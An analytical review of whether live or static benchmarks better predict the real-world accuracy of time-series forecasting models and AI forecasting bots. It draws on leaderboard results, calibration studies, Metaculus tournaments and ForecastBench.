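A live benchmark uses recent data and avoids leakage, but its scores are usually based on far fewer independent forecasts than a static test's. Which score better predicts future performance depends on the size of each effect. Nobody has measured them all for one model, so the calculations below use invented numbers.

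### An error budget

Suppose the hospital wants to predict a model's average error next month, as a percentage of the actual number of patients. All it has is a test score, which can differ from next month's error for four reasons:

- Leakage has made the score too good.
- Conditions have drifted since the date of the test data.
- The test covers a different task, such as forecasting web traffic.
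- The test has too few forecasts for good and bad luck to cancel out.

If these effects are unrelated, their squares add up:

expected squared miss = leakage bias² + (drift variance per month × age of the data in months) + mismatch² + noise variance

The miss is the difference between the score and next month's average error. The drift term treats the model's error as a random walk, so the error is likely to be further from its starting value as time passes.

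Suppose the static test has 10,000 independent forecasts on data that are 24 months old, and the live test has 200 on data that are three months old. If individual forecast errors have a variance of 400, the noise variance is 400 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 for the static test and 400 ÷ 200 = 2 for the live one. Assume for now that both tests match the hospital's task.

The table shows two cases. In the leaky, changing case, leakage improves the static score by 3 percentage points and the drift variance is 0.25 a month. In the clean, stable case, there is no leakage and the drift variance is 0.01 a month.

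| Part of the squared miss | Leaky, changing: static | Leaky, changing: live | Clean, stable: static | Clean, stable: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift | 6 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Noise | 0.04 | 2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Total | 15.04 | 2.75 | 0.28 | 2.03 |

Taking square roots gives a typical error of 3.9 points for the static score and 1.7 for the live score in the leaky, changing case. In the clean, stable case, the typical error is 0.5 points for the static score and 1.4 for the live score.

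The live test needs 28 independent forecasts to match the static one in the leaky, changing case, but 1,600 in the clean, stable case. With the original 200 forecasts and no leakage, the live score predicts better if the drift variance is above about 0.09 a month. With no drift, the live score predicts better if the leakage bias is above 1.4 points.

A known leakage bias would do no harm, because the hospital could correct for it. In the leaky, changing case, the correction would reduce the static score's squared miss from 15.04 to 6.04. But estimating the bias requires outside evidence, as Zhang and Stadie showed.

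Mismatch can reverse either result. Suppose the static test uses visits to other hospitals and has a mismatch of 1 point, while the live test uses GitHub activity and has a mismatch of 4 points. Squaring these adds 1 to the static total and 16 to the live total. In the leaky, changing case, the squared miss is then 16.04 for the static score and 18.75 for the live score, so the static score predicts slightly better even though its test is old and leaky.

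The live score's advantage also depends on how the error drifts. If the error rises steadily by 0.1 points a month, it rises by 2.4 points in the 24 months after the static score and by 0.3 in the three months after the live one. The squared miss from drift is then 5.76 for the static score and 0.09 for the live one, a much larger ratio than with random drift. If the error instead follows the seasons, a score from last January may predict next January's error better than one from October.

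### How much old data to keep

Forecasters don't have to choose between the newest data and all of it. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied how many recent periods to average when estimating a model's current error. With one observation per period and an expected error that changes by at most Δ from one period to the next, averaging the last k periods gives a miss of at most about

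(k − 1)Δ + 1/√k

ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The first term is the most that drift can contribute, and the second is noise. The best k is roughly Δ to the power −2/3, which is about 100 periods if Δ is 0.001 and four if Δ is 0.125.

Han and colleagues then tested this on real data by choosing among several models in each period according to their recent performance. In one task, the models estimated the share of machine learning papers that were about deep learning, which drifted slowly over 200 weeks. Choosing by the latest week alone gave an average squared error of 0.0067, compared with 0.0017 when choosing by the last 64 weeks. A single week's result was very noisy because they used only five papers a week to compare the models.

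Apartment prices in Dubai changed more abruptly, and using older data raised the error from 0.069 when choosing by the last four months to 0.095 when using the whole history. Han and colleagues also developed a method that uses the data to pick how many periods to include. It did nearly as well as the best fixed choice for Dubai, but its squared error on the papers was 0.0024, about 40% above the best.

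### Why choosing a model is easier than predicting its error

If the hospital only wants to choose between two models, it needs to know the difference between their error rates. Suppose model A has an error rate of 20% on a static test and model B has 22%. If leakage lowered both rates by 3 points on the test, and harder conditions have since raised both by 4 points, the error rates in use will be 27% and 29%. The test underestimated both by 7 points, but A is still the better choice. If leakage had helped only A, the rates in use would be 27% and 26%, and a hospital relying on the test would choose the wrong model.

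Han and colleagues prove more generally that the loss from choosing the wrong model is never more than the error in the estimated difference between the two. That error can be small even when both scores are far off.

In the error budget, suppose that leakage helps both models equally, and that their drift and noise each have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the difference is then 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 times the variance for one model. In the leaky, changing case, the squared miss on the difference is 1.21 for the static test and 0.55 for the live one. The live test still predicts better, but the ratio of static to live squared miss falls from 5.5 to 2.2. If leakage helps one model 3 points more than the other, the static figure rises to 10.21.

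So when choosing a model, the size of the leakage or drift matters less than how unevenly it affects the candidates. Leakage probably does affect them unevenly, as the results for Moirai suggested.

Research on forecasting methods shows that a test can predict errors poorly and still be useful for choosing models. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) compared ways of estimating a model's later error on 62 real series. Ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the data, was the best method on stationary series, whose statistical properties stay the same over time. On the other series it was one of the worst, and holding out the latest data worked better.

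*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) compared ways of testing models by using each to choose among 50 models on each of 3,111 time series. The model chosen by shuffled cross-validation typically had an error on later data 0.32% above that of the best available model, compared with 0.28% for the best selection methods. Testing once on the final stretch of data was the worst method, at 0.58%. For choosing a model, testing on several parts of the data mattered more than keeping the data in time order.

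None of the methods picked the best of the 50 models more than 10% of the time, although picking at random would have succeeded only 2% of the time. Missing the best model lost little accuracy because many of the models were about equally good. Cerqueira and colleagues trained every model on the series it was forecasting, so their results don't cover leakage through pretraining.

Language models show the same contrast. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* predicted 19 models' accuracy each month from either the previous month's score or the average of all earlier months. The previous month's score had a 19.8% lower error. After the researchers removed the part of the error that all 19 models shared, which can't affect their ranking, the advantage fell to 3.3%. The previous month's score was worse than the average at picking the best model.

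For yearly scores, the advantage of the latest score fell only from 35.1% to 25.5%, and that score did help pick the best model. One likely reason is that a year's score contains less noise than a month's. Chronos-2 forecasts of each model's monthly accuracy, based on its past scores, kept a 23.3% advantage over the long average, so recent data can help with monthly choices when combined with older data.

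A model can also keep the highest long average after others have overtaken it. When models sorted scientific papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest long average in all 11 years tested, although a version of Qwen3-32B was best in ten of them.

### What a direct test would look like

To find out whether live scores predict later performance better than static ones, researchers could do the following:

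1. Choose a date and a set of models released before it, and leave the models unchanged from then on.
2. On that date, record each model's static score and its live score so far. Also record its score on a backtest covering the same months as the live test.
3. In the following months, score the models on a task that none of these tests used, such as the hospital's daily visits.
4. Compare how well each earlier score predicts the order of the models and the size of their errors.
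5. Repeat the process with other dates and other tasks.

The recent backtest shows whether any advantage of the live score comes from newer data or from recording forecasts in advance. Some evidence suggests that the backtest and live scores would be close. *FinForesight* (2026) compared language models' scores on financial questions in live tests and in backtests covering periods after the models' training cutoffs. With ordinary web search, the backtest scores were much higher. Restricting the search by date and filtering out leaks reduced the average gap by about 76%, to 0.0285. On one type of task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap fell from 0.23 to 0.008. These results show that careful backtests can give scores similar to those of live tests, but they don't show which better predicts performance in a later period.

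Predicting the size of errors on a new task requires converting scores from the old one, because a MASE of 0.7 on electricity might correspond to 0.9 on hospital visits. Researchers could estimate the conversion from some of the models and test it on the rest. It is simpler to compare the models' rankings on the two tasks, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

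A single test would probably include too few models to show whether the live score predicts better than the static one. Correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 from two separate groups of models differ significantly only if each group has at least about 50 models. Scoring the same models both ways requires fewer, but TS-Arena's organisers entered only 13 foundation models. The test therefore needs to cover several tasks and dates.

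In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks for AI agents should be judged by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between a model's rank on the test and its rank on new cases. They think rankings on current leaderboards carry over poorly to new cases, and they set thresholds in advance for results that would refute this view. For example, they expect the correlation to be below 0.85 on at least two of three kinds of new case. But they have not run the experiment and have no data linking rankings to results in actual use.

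### Has anyone run it?

No published study seems to have fully compared how well live and static scores predict reliability after deployment. *LiveHouse-TS* compares static and live rankings but doesn't check which better predicts results in a later period, and Garza and colleagues leave the question to future research.

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) compares trading methods in a backtest, in paper trading, which uses current prices but no real money, and in live trading. On average, the paper-trading results were closer than the backtest results to the live results. However, paper and live trading covered the same market period, so a method that happened to suit that market would have done well in both. A fair test would use paper-trading results from before the live period began.

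*FORESIGHT-9* (2026), another study of trading, tested whether agents' rankings in replays of past markets held in nine scenarios the agents had not seen. Only 17 of 54 pairwise orders held, fewer than the 27 expected by chance. But the study compared only four agents and used the same replay ranking for all nine comparisons, so this is weak evidence that replays mislead. The study also had no earlier live score, so it can't show whether one would have predicted better than the replay.

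The language-model study comes closest on timing, because it used only earlier scores to predict later ones. But it had no live scores and predicted performance only on the same task, so it can't show whether the scores predict performance in a different use.

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tested whether a ranking of language models held on a different task. It ranked the models by how well they forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, then by how well they forecast the effects of 33 real changes at organisations. Siddiqui and Perera set the criteria in advance, disguised the cases and checked whether the models already knew the outcomes. The two rankings were similar. All the real changes had already happened, and the study included no live benchmark, but the same design could compare a static score with a live one.

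## Do live and static tests rank time-series models differently?

If live and static benchmarks rank models the same way, someone choosing a model could save money by relying on the static one. *LiveHouse-TS* makes the best-known claim that the rankings differ, reporting "a dramatic reshuffling" of static rankings under live conditions.

LiveHouse-TS compares its live ranking of eight foundation models with the rankings from three static benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, using CRPS for all four. The static rankings are largely the same, with Chronos-2 first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, and Chronos-Bolt and Sundial near the bottom. In the live ranking, Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 lead, and Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 drop to the bottom. The paper concludes that strong static accuracy does not guarantee robust performance in deployment.

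Leakage probably isn't the main reason models rank as they do on static tests. In *It's TIME*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and the same three models still led. But the order below the top changed with the averaging method and the type of series. For example, Toto came third on non-stationary series and sixth on stationary ones. A benchmark with a different mix of series can therefore rank models differently whether or not it is live.

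### The reversal appears in only one measure

*LiveHouse-TS* ranks twelve methods on each of ten series and averages each method's ranks. The table shows the eight foundation models and two of the four simple methods. RMSE, or root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count heavily.

| Model | Average place by RMSE | By percentage error | By CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
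| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 3.85 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 4.90 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 4.30 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 3.70 | 2.30 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.80 | 5.10 | 4.70 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 6.45 | 3.15 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 7.10 | 6.15 | 3.90 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 | 8.70 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.35 | 10.00 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 5.05 | 2.95 |

The three models that rank highest on static tests also lead the live benchmark on RMSE. On percentage error, Moirai-2.0 is slightly ahead of TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex. The static leaders fall behind only on CRPS, where TimesFM-2.5 ranks below ARIMA, a statistical method from the 1970s.

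Toto-1.0 ranks second by CRPS but last of the twelve methods by RMSE. This may be because the benchmark uses the mean of each forecast distribution to calculate RMSE and the median to calculate percentage error. Toto's distributions allow for extreme values, which can move the mean a long way but hardly affect the median.

The team explains the reversal by saying that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 forecast single values well but produce poorly calibrated distributions. The scores for individual series suggest a different explanation.

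### Why the CRPS scores look wrong

CRPS has the same units as the data, so researchers usually divide it by the size of the actual values before comparing series. A single-value forecast that is off by 1% then scores about 0.01, and a good distribution scores slightly lower. The table compares the CRPS of three groups of methods on five of the ten series.

| Series | Percentage error, all foundation models | CRPS: Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 | CRPS: other five foundation models | CRPS: four simple methods |
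|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price | 0.8–2.0% | 0.112–0.136 | 0.008–0.018 | 0.099–0.117 |
| Flow of the Potomac | 0.7–1.0% | 0.139–0.172 | 0.007–0.010 | 0.111–0.132 |
| Temperature at San Francisco airport | 2.6–4.6% | 0.408–0.499 | 0.026–0.039 | 0.301–0.435 |
| Earthquakes worldwide | 48–58% | 0.345–0.481 | 0.262–0.371 | 0.338–0.556 |
| Water level at San Francisco | 28–72% | 0.147–0.174 | 0.151–0.365 | 0.514–0.621 |

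On bitcoin, five foundation models have a CRPS close to their percentage error, as expected. Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 all have a percentage error of 1.0%, but their CRPS is more than ten times as high as it should be. The four simple methods have the same problem.

Very wide forecast distributions could in principle cause this, but it is hard to believe that they did. A model with a bell-shaped distribution centred on the right price would need a standard deviation of about 45% of the price to score 0.112. With bitcoin near $65,000, it would be giving an 80% chance that the next day's price would be between about $27,000 and $103,000. Three leading models would all have had to make such forecasts, and four simple methods, which get their distributions in a different way, would have had to be just as far off.

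More likely, the team calculated the scores on different scales. *LiveHouse-TS* describes two ways to calculate CRPS. One appendix uses a version that is normally divided by the size of the actual values. Another first rescales each series by its recent average and spread, which gives a steady series a much higher score for the same percentage error. In the team's sample data, the standard deviation was only 2% of the average for bitcoin and 7% for the Potomac, two of the three series with the largest gaps between the groups. It was 38% for earthquakes, where the gap is small, and 55% for the water level, where the three static leaders score better than most of the other five. The airport temperature doesn't fit this pattern, so a difference in scale can't be the whole explanation.

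The RMSE figures don't match their description either. The team says it calculated them on rescaled series, but the table gives Chronos-2 an RMSE of 484 for bitcoin, which must be in dollars.

### Signs that the models faced different periods

The team also uses Kendall's tau to measure whether each model's errors mostly rose (positive values) or fell (negative values) over the test. For earthquakes, errors mostly rose for the three static leaders and the four simple methods, with tau between 0.35 and 0.43. They mostly fell for the other five foundation models, with tau between −0.42 and −0.27.

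Chronos-2 and a simple moving average work very differently, so a rise in both their errors probably means that the earthquake counts became harder to forecast. That should have raised Moirai-2.0's errors too, but they fell. The obvious explanation is that the team scored the models whose errors rose on different dates from those whose errors fell.

The Wikipedia series provides stronger evidence. The five models' tau values there are 1, −1, 1, 0.333 and 0, all of which are possible with only four forecasts. With twenty or thirty forecasts, a tau of 1 would mean that the error rose every time. The other seven methods have values such as 0.70 and 0.87, which four forecasts can't produce, so the two groups almost certainly had different numbers of forecasts.

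Either problem would invalidate the CRPS ranking. If the dates differ, the RMSE ranking is unreliable too, so its agreement with the static benchmarks doesn't prove them right.

An appendix to *LiveHouse-TS* compares the models more fairly, by scoring each pair only on forecasts that both completed. Chronos-2 has the highest average win rate by CRPS, at 63%, followed by TiRex at 62% and Moirai-2.0 at 55%. TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and Chronos-2 lead by squared error, with win rates between 67% and 68%. The models that lead static tests therefore also lead the live benchmark when they are compared on the same forecasts.

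The weekly CRPS rankings also support this, since the lead alternates among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. These rankings cover weeks 27 to 30 (29 June to 26 July by the usual numbering), while the main results cover June. The order may really have changed between the two months, in which case anyone who used June's live ranking to choose a model for July would have done worse than someone who used the static benchmarks.

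The team attributes the reversal to differences in how well the models handle drift, citing Moirai-2.0, which had the steadiest errors of all twelve methods. But Toto-1.0 had the least steady errors and still came second by CRPS. Comparing steadiness also tells us little if the models were tested on different dates. At San Francisco airport, the standard deviation of the squared errors is 26 to 27 for the static leaders and simple methods, and below 4 for the other five models. A few days of unusual weather or faulty data could produce this split if only the first group was tested on those days.

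The team could settle this by recalculating the June table using only forecasts that all twelve methods completed. The team stores a score for every model, series and forecast but publishes only summaries, so outsiders can't easily do this.

### Are the static leaders badly calibrated?

Other researchers have measured calibration directly. If emergency visits stay within a model's 90% upper limit on only 80% of days, the model is off by 10 percentage points. The probabilistic calibration error averages such gaps over several probability levels, usually from 10% to 90%.

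*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measured calibration error for 14 models on 55 forecasting tasks from GIFT-Eval. The error was 5.0 points for TiRex, 6.4 for Chronos-2, 7.4 for TimesFM-2.5 and 14.7 for Sundial. Sundial had the worst calibration in the study, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes. However, *LiveHouse-TS* ranks Sundial third by CRPS, far above Chronos-2.

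Chronos-2 was poorly calibrated on daily traffic data from Seattle, where its 90% intervals contained only 77% of outcomes. Those intervals were too narrow, but its bitcoin score would require intervals that were far too wide.

The study doesn't cover Moirai-2.0 or Toto-1.0, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared Moirai-2.0 with TiRex, TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and YingLong on six datasets, including hospital-style data such as glucose levels and heart rates. Calibration errors were mostly around 5 points or less, except on patent data, where every method did worse. No model was clearly better calibrated than the others.

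Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas tested both Moirai-2.0 and Toto in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*. In one experiment, the models forecast the number of vehicles at a Romanian road junction, second by second. TimesFM and Moirai were almost perfectly calibrated at a horizon of ten seconds, but at 30 minutes, the longest horizon, TimesFM's 80% intervals contained only about 7% of the outcomes and Moirai's about 24%. At 30 minutes, the coverage of Chronos-2, TiRex and Toto was still within about 7 percentage points of the intended 80%.

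These results support part of the LiveHouse-TS team's explanation, because TimesFM can be accurate but badly calibrated. But Moirai, which the team ranks first, was also badly calibrated, and Chronos-2 was not. Michael and colleagues used only three series, so their results may not hold for others.

All three studies used past data, so they can't rule out that calibration gets worse in live use. The GIFT-Eval study contains some evidence that it might. The study used a simple adjustment to correct each model's probabilities. This reduced calibration error by 37% when the adjustment was fitted to the earliest fifth of the forecasts and tested on later ones, but by 67% when it was fitted to forecasts drawn at random from the whole period. A test that mixed old and new data would therefore have greatly overstated how much the correction helps in practice, although a backtest in time order is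 enough to reveal this.

### A benchmark with public, blind and live parts

LePage and Hultgren (2026), in *FUTURE-TS Empirical Benchmarking*, scored 47 models on 15 tasks, of which seven were public, five were in a "blind archive" and three were live. A different model led each group. Toto-2.0-1B, the overall winner, ranked first on the live tasks, third on the blind ones and eighth on the public ones. Another version of Toto 2.0 led the public tasks, and a version of TiRex led the blind ones.

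The three groups contain different tasks, which could explain why live and static tests seem to favour different models. The live tasks are weekly carbon dioxide levels in Hawaii, daily pedestrian counts in Melbourne and sudden increases in requests to New York's 311 service. A different model came first on each, and Toto-2.0-1B came first on none. With three tasks and 47 models, the choice of tasks has a large effect on which model comes first.

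The live group also appears to be a backtest. LePage and Hultgren produced the results in a single run dated 4 June, giving the models the history that would have been available at earlier dates.

The live tasks make up a fifth of the benchmark but 40% of the overall score. Chronos-2 had the best average rank across all 15 tasks and Toto-2.0-1B the fifth best, although the leading models' uncertainty ranges overlapped. LePage and Hultgren work for TSFM.ai, which hosts the models they compared, so they have a commercial interest in the field. They acknowledge that one run can't show whether a ranking is stable.

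### Results from TS-Arena and Impermanent

In *TS-Arena*'s replay of 2025, Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 had the highest Elo ratings, although the gaps between them were small. Chronos-Bolt and Sundial ranked lower, as they did on the static benchmarks.

Newer versions of a model also beat older ones in both the replay and TIME. In the replay, Moirai-2.0 was 150 points ahead of the best version of the original Moirai, and TimesFM-2.5 was 62 points ahead of TimesFM-2.0.

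The models' order depended on the type of forecast. TimesFM-2.5 ranked second when forecasting one day ahead at 15-minute intervals, and fourth when forecasting three days ahead at hourly intervals. Moirai-2.0 ranked fifth on the first task and third on the second. These rankings use MASE, so they don't test the claimed reversal in CRPS. They also come from a replay, in which some scores may cover dates before the models were released.

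Garza and colleagues report both MASE and CRPS results for Impermanent. In their snapshot of 12 February 2026, the four foundation models ranked above seven simpler methods on both measures. By MASE, TiRex had the best average rank at 2.94, just ahead of TimesFM-2.5 at 2.98. By CRPS, TimesFM-2.5 was far ahead at 2.04, and Moirai-2.0 was second at 4.17.

TimesFM-2.5 came first by CRPS on this live benchmark but ninth of twelve in the main results of *LiveHouse-TS*. Its rank differs as much between the two live benchmarks as it does between *LiveHouse-TS* and the static ones.

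Impermanent's CRPS figures are also puzzling. Garza and colleagues divide each score by that of a model that always forecasts zero, so a score above 1 is worse than forecasting zero. The foundation models' single-value forecasts were typically better than zero, with median MASE scores between 0.61 and 0.79, but their forecast distributions were typically worse, with median CRPS scores between 1.06 and 2.34. Many GitHub series stay close to zero, which makes such ratios unstable. The snapshot also includes at most about five forecast origins at each frequency, because the benchmark had just started.

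The table shows how the four models that appear in all these tests ranked against each other. The *LiveHouse-TS* ranking uses the comparisons on shared forecasts.

| Test | Measure | Chronos-2 | TiRex | TimesFM-2.5 | Moirai-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three static benchmarks | CRPS | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 4 |
| TS-Arena, 2025 replay | Elo, from MASE | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Impermanent | MASE | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
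| Impermanent | CRPS | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| LiveHouse-TS | Squared error | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveHouse-TS | CRPS | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The table does not support the claimed reversal. Moirai-2.0 never comes first, and Chronos-2 comes first in two of the five rankings on newer data. Toto-1.0 is harder to judge because neither TS-Arena nor Impermanent tested it.

The static benchmarks did not predict the exact order, however. Chronos-2 led all three static benchmarks but came last of the four models on GitHub activity. This could be because the GitHub data are newer, because they are burstier than most other series, or because there were so few forecast origins. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run the same models on older GitHub data as well.

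The static rankings are good enough for drawing up a shortlist of models, since their three leaders also did well on newer data. Neither the static rankings nor, so far, the live ones are good enough for picking the best model from that shortlist. The hospital would learn more by backtesting the four models on its own daily counts.

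## Does the best forecaster in one period stay the best in the next?

A live score helps someone choose a model only if the models that did well last season also do well next season. The weekly changes of leader in *LiveHouse-TS* cover only four weeks, too few to show whether they do. Some contests for language models and for epidemic forecasts have run much longer.

### How much of a ranking is luck

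A season's score reflects skill and luck, including luck in which questions came up. If forecasters' skills stay the same and each season's luck is independent, the expected correlation between two seasons' scores is

skill variance ÷ (skill variance + luck variance)

where skill variance measures how much the forecasters really differ. Suppose the luck variance is 5. In a field of strong and weak forecasters with a skill variance of 45, the correlation is 0.9, so the order hardly changes. Among the leaders alone, the skill variance might be only 1. The correlation is then 0.17, and next season's order will look almost random.

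If skills also change between seasons, we must multiply the result by the correlation between old and new skills. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 0.9 for the whole field to 0.45.

### Six seasons of bots against professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, which are programs that use language models to forecast without human help. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their past records, answer some of the same questions. In recent seasons the professionals had two or three days per question and could discuss it, while the bots had two hours at most. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

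Metaculus combines the best bots' forecasts into a team forecast, does the same for the professionals, and scores each question as

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

using the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 75%, the score is −22. Zero means the teams did equally well. The table combines figures from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

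| Season | Bots in the team | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row follows from that p-value and is consistent with a modest lead for either group.

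The professionals finished ahead of the bots in all six seasons, so past results were a good guide to the winner, though not to the size of the gap. In spring, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the 99 shared questions. If each team were equally likely to win a question, a split that uneven would occur only about one time in 100. The average scores were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

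### Did the bots improve, or did the questions change?

Metaculus points out that the intervals on the first four scores are so wide that the true score could have been about −15 throughout, even though the bots appear to fall further behind. The questions were also all yes-or-no in 2024, but Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025. That season the bots scored −37.5 on multiple-choice questions but −9.8 on yes-or-no questions, close to their −8.9 the season before. Most of the apparent decline between those two seasons therefore came from the new kinds of question.

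The improvement of almost 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck in the questions. The bots did better on all three kinds of question. The further one-point improvement in summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784).

But most of the bots in the 2026 teams were not in the 2025 teams, and a bot's maker may change it even during a season. To see what happens to a bot that stays roughly the same, Metaculus kept entering one that gives GPT-4o a simple prompt and some news. It placed 4th of 55 bots, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96.

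Metaculus takes this as evidence that the other bots improved, but the bot's rank would also fall if its own forecasts got worse. A language model's knowledge goes out of date, and Metaculus' review *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a backtest in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. The bot also wasn't quite constant, since its news source and prompt changed and OpenAI updated GPT-4o. A similar bot using Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed more erratically, finishing 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th in the same four seasons.

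### Which bots kept their places?

Metaculus picks each season's team by ranking the bots on questions that the professionals don't answer, so the member lists show which bots stayed near the top from season to season.

Two bots, pgodzinai and manticAI, made the team in Q1 2025, Q2 2025 and spring 2026. If places were drawn at random, a bot that entered all three seasons would have about a 1 in 750 chance of doing this. According to Wilson and Bash, twsummerbot placed 8th, 9th and 8th in the first three seasons. It made the team in the fourth but was no longer on it by spring 2026. GreeneiBot2 made the Q1 2025 team, missed the next one, and won the spring 2026 tournament.

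Metaculus' own bots, which stay the same during a season, kept their places less often than bots from outside developers. Five Metaculus bots were in the Q1 2025 team and none of them made the next one, although three others with newer OpenAI models did. Of the five bots from outside developers, three kept their places. ManticAI's developers said they made improvements throughout Q1 2025 and planned to replace its main model in the next quarter. The lasting advantage was probably the developers' ability to keep up, which matters to a customer who buys a service that its developer keeps updating. It is less relevant to an organisation that installs a model and leaves it alone.

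Comparing rankings within a season gives the bots less time to change. In spring 2026, the bots shared 99 questions with the professionals. Of the ten bots chosen by their performance on the other questions, six also ranked in the top ten on those 99. Random ranking of the tournament's 173 bots would give an average overlap of less than one. GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas head both lists.

The order within the top ten bots is much less informative. Their average scores in the full spring tournament ran from 13.2 to 18.9, where 0 is the average for all participants. The variance of those ten averages is 4.6, and the published intervals imply a variance from luck of about 5.4 for each bot, so luck could explain the whole spread. This comparison is rough because the bots answered many of the same questions, so some of the luck affected them alike, but Metaculus also found that none of the ten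 was clearly better than the others.

The best search provider for a forecasting bot also changed from season to season. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reported that bots using the news service AskNews did better than those using two rivals, though not significantly. Over three seasons of such tests, no provider had a consistent advantage, so a developer could not rely on one season's winner to do best in the next.

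Some of the same bots do well in other contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 laertes was first, cassi fourth and manticAI fifth in the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete against the public. The Cup was still in progress. Laertes had been in the bot team in the spring tournament, where cassi placed sixth. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose bots compete in these contests, and compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

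### What has moved on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 finding of probable parity with superforecasters, and Good Judgment's objections to it, concern how to compare forecasters who answered different questions. A forecaster's rank on the leaderboard can also change a lot even when its forecasts do not. The public's median forecast, which the organisers collected in 2024, once ranked second to the superforecasters but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. Those forecasts were fixed, so the drop mainly reflects the arrival of better language models.

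The superforecasters held first place for much longer because their lead was larger. In October 2025 their Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. In May 2026 AI systems matched them on questions about datasets, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions by July. The Forecasting Research Institute found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were probably on par with the superforecasters on the main leaderboard.

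The overall trend was easier to predict than the order of the systems. In October 2025 the institute estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year and would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Four months before that central date, it reported that they had probably done so. The estimate could be roughly right even if nobody knew which company's system would match superforecasters first.

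The preliminary leaderboard ranks a system once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days, while the main one does so after 50 days. The institute's analysis suggests that early rankings are stable. But the 50-day ranking includes the questions that resolved in the first ten days, so the two rankings should agree to some extent even if the later results were unrelated to the early ones. A stricter test would compare the early ranking with results on the later questions alone.

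A system can also keep a good record without much skill of its own. Good Judgment points to the institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A model that copies prices will keep scoring well as long as the markets are accurate and the prompt includes their prices. Its record is weak evidence of how well it would forecast a hospital's admissions, for which there is no market.

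### Do generally capable models forecast better?

If forecasting skill follows general ability, a user could learn something about a new model's forecasting from its general ability, before it has a live record. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested whether skill follows ability in simulated worlds from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight.

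A model reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecasts what will have happened by later turns, up to turn 270. For example, it might give the probability that a civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The program then continues the game and scores the forecasts. Nobody has to wait for real events, and the answers can't be found on the web.

Across 30 models, the ranking on these yes-or-no questions had a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of general ability, was 0.48. Both correlations are statistically significant (p = 0.018 and p = 0.007), but they are imprecise because there are so few models. The 95% interval for the first runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so it is unclear whether ForecastBench or the Epoch index agrees better with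 the simulation.

If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.43 means that two models chosen at random will be in the same order on both tests about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of this size is useful for ruling out weak models but not for choosing between two good ones.

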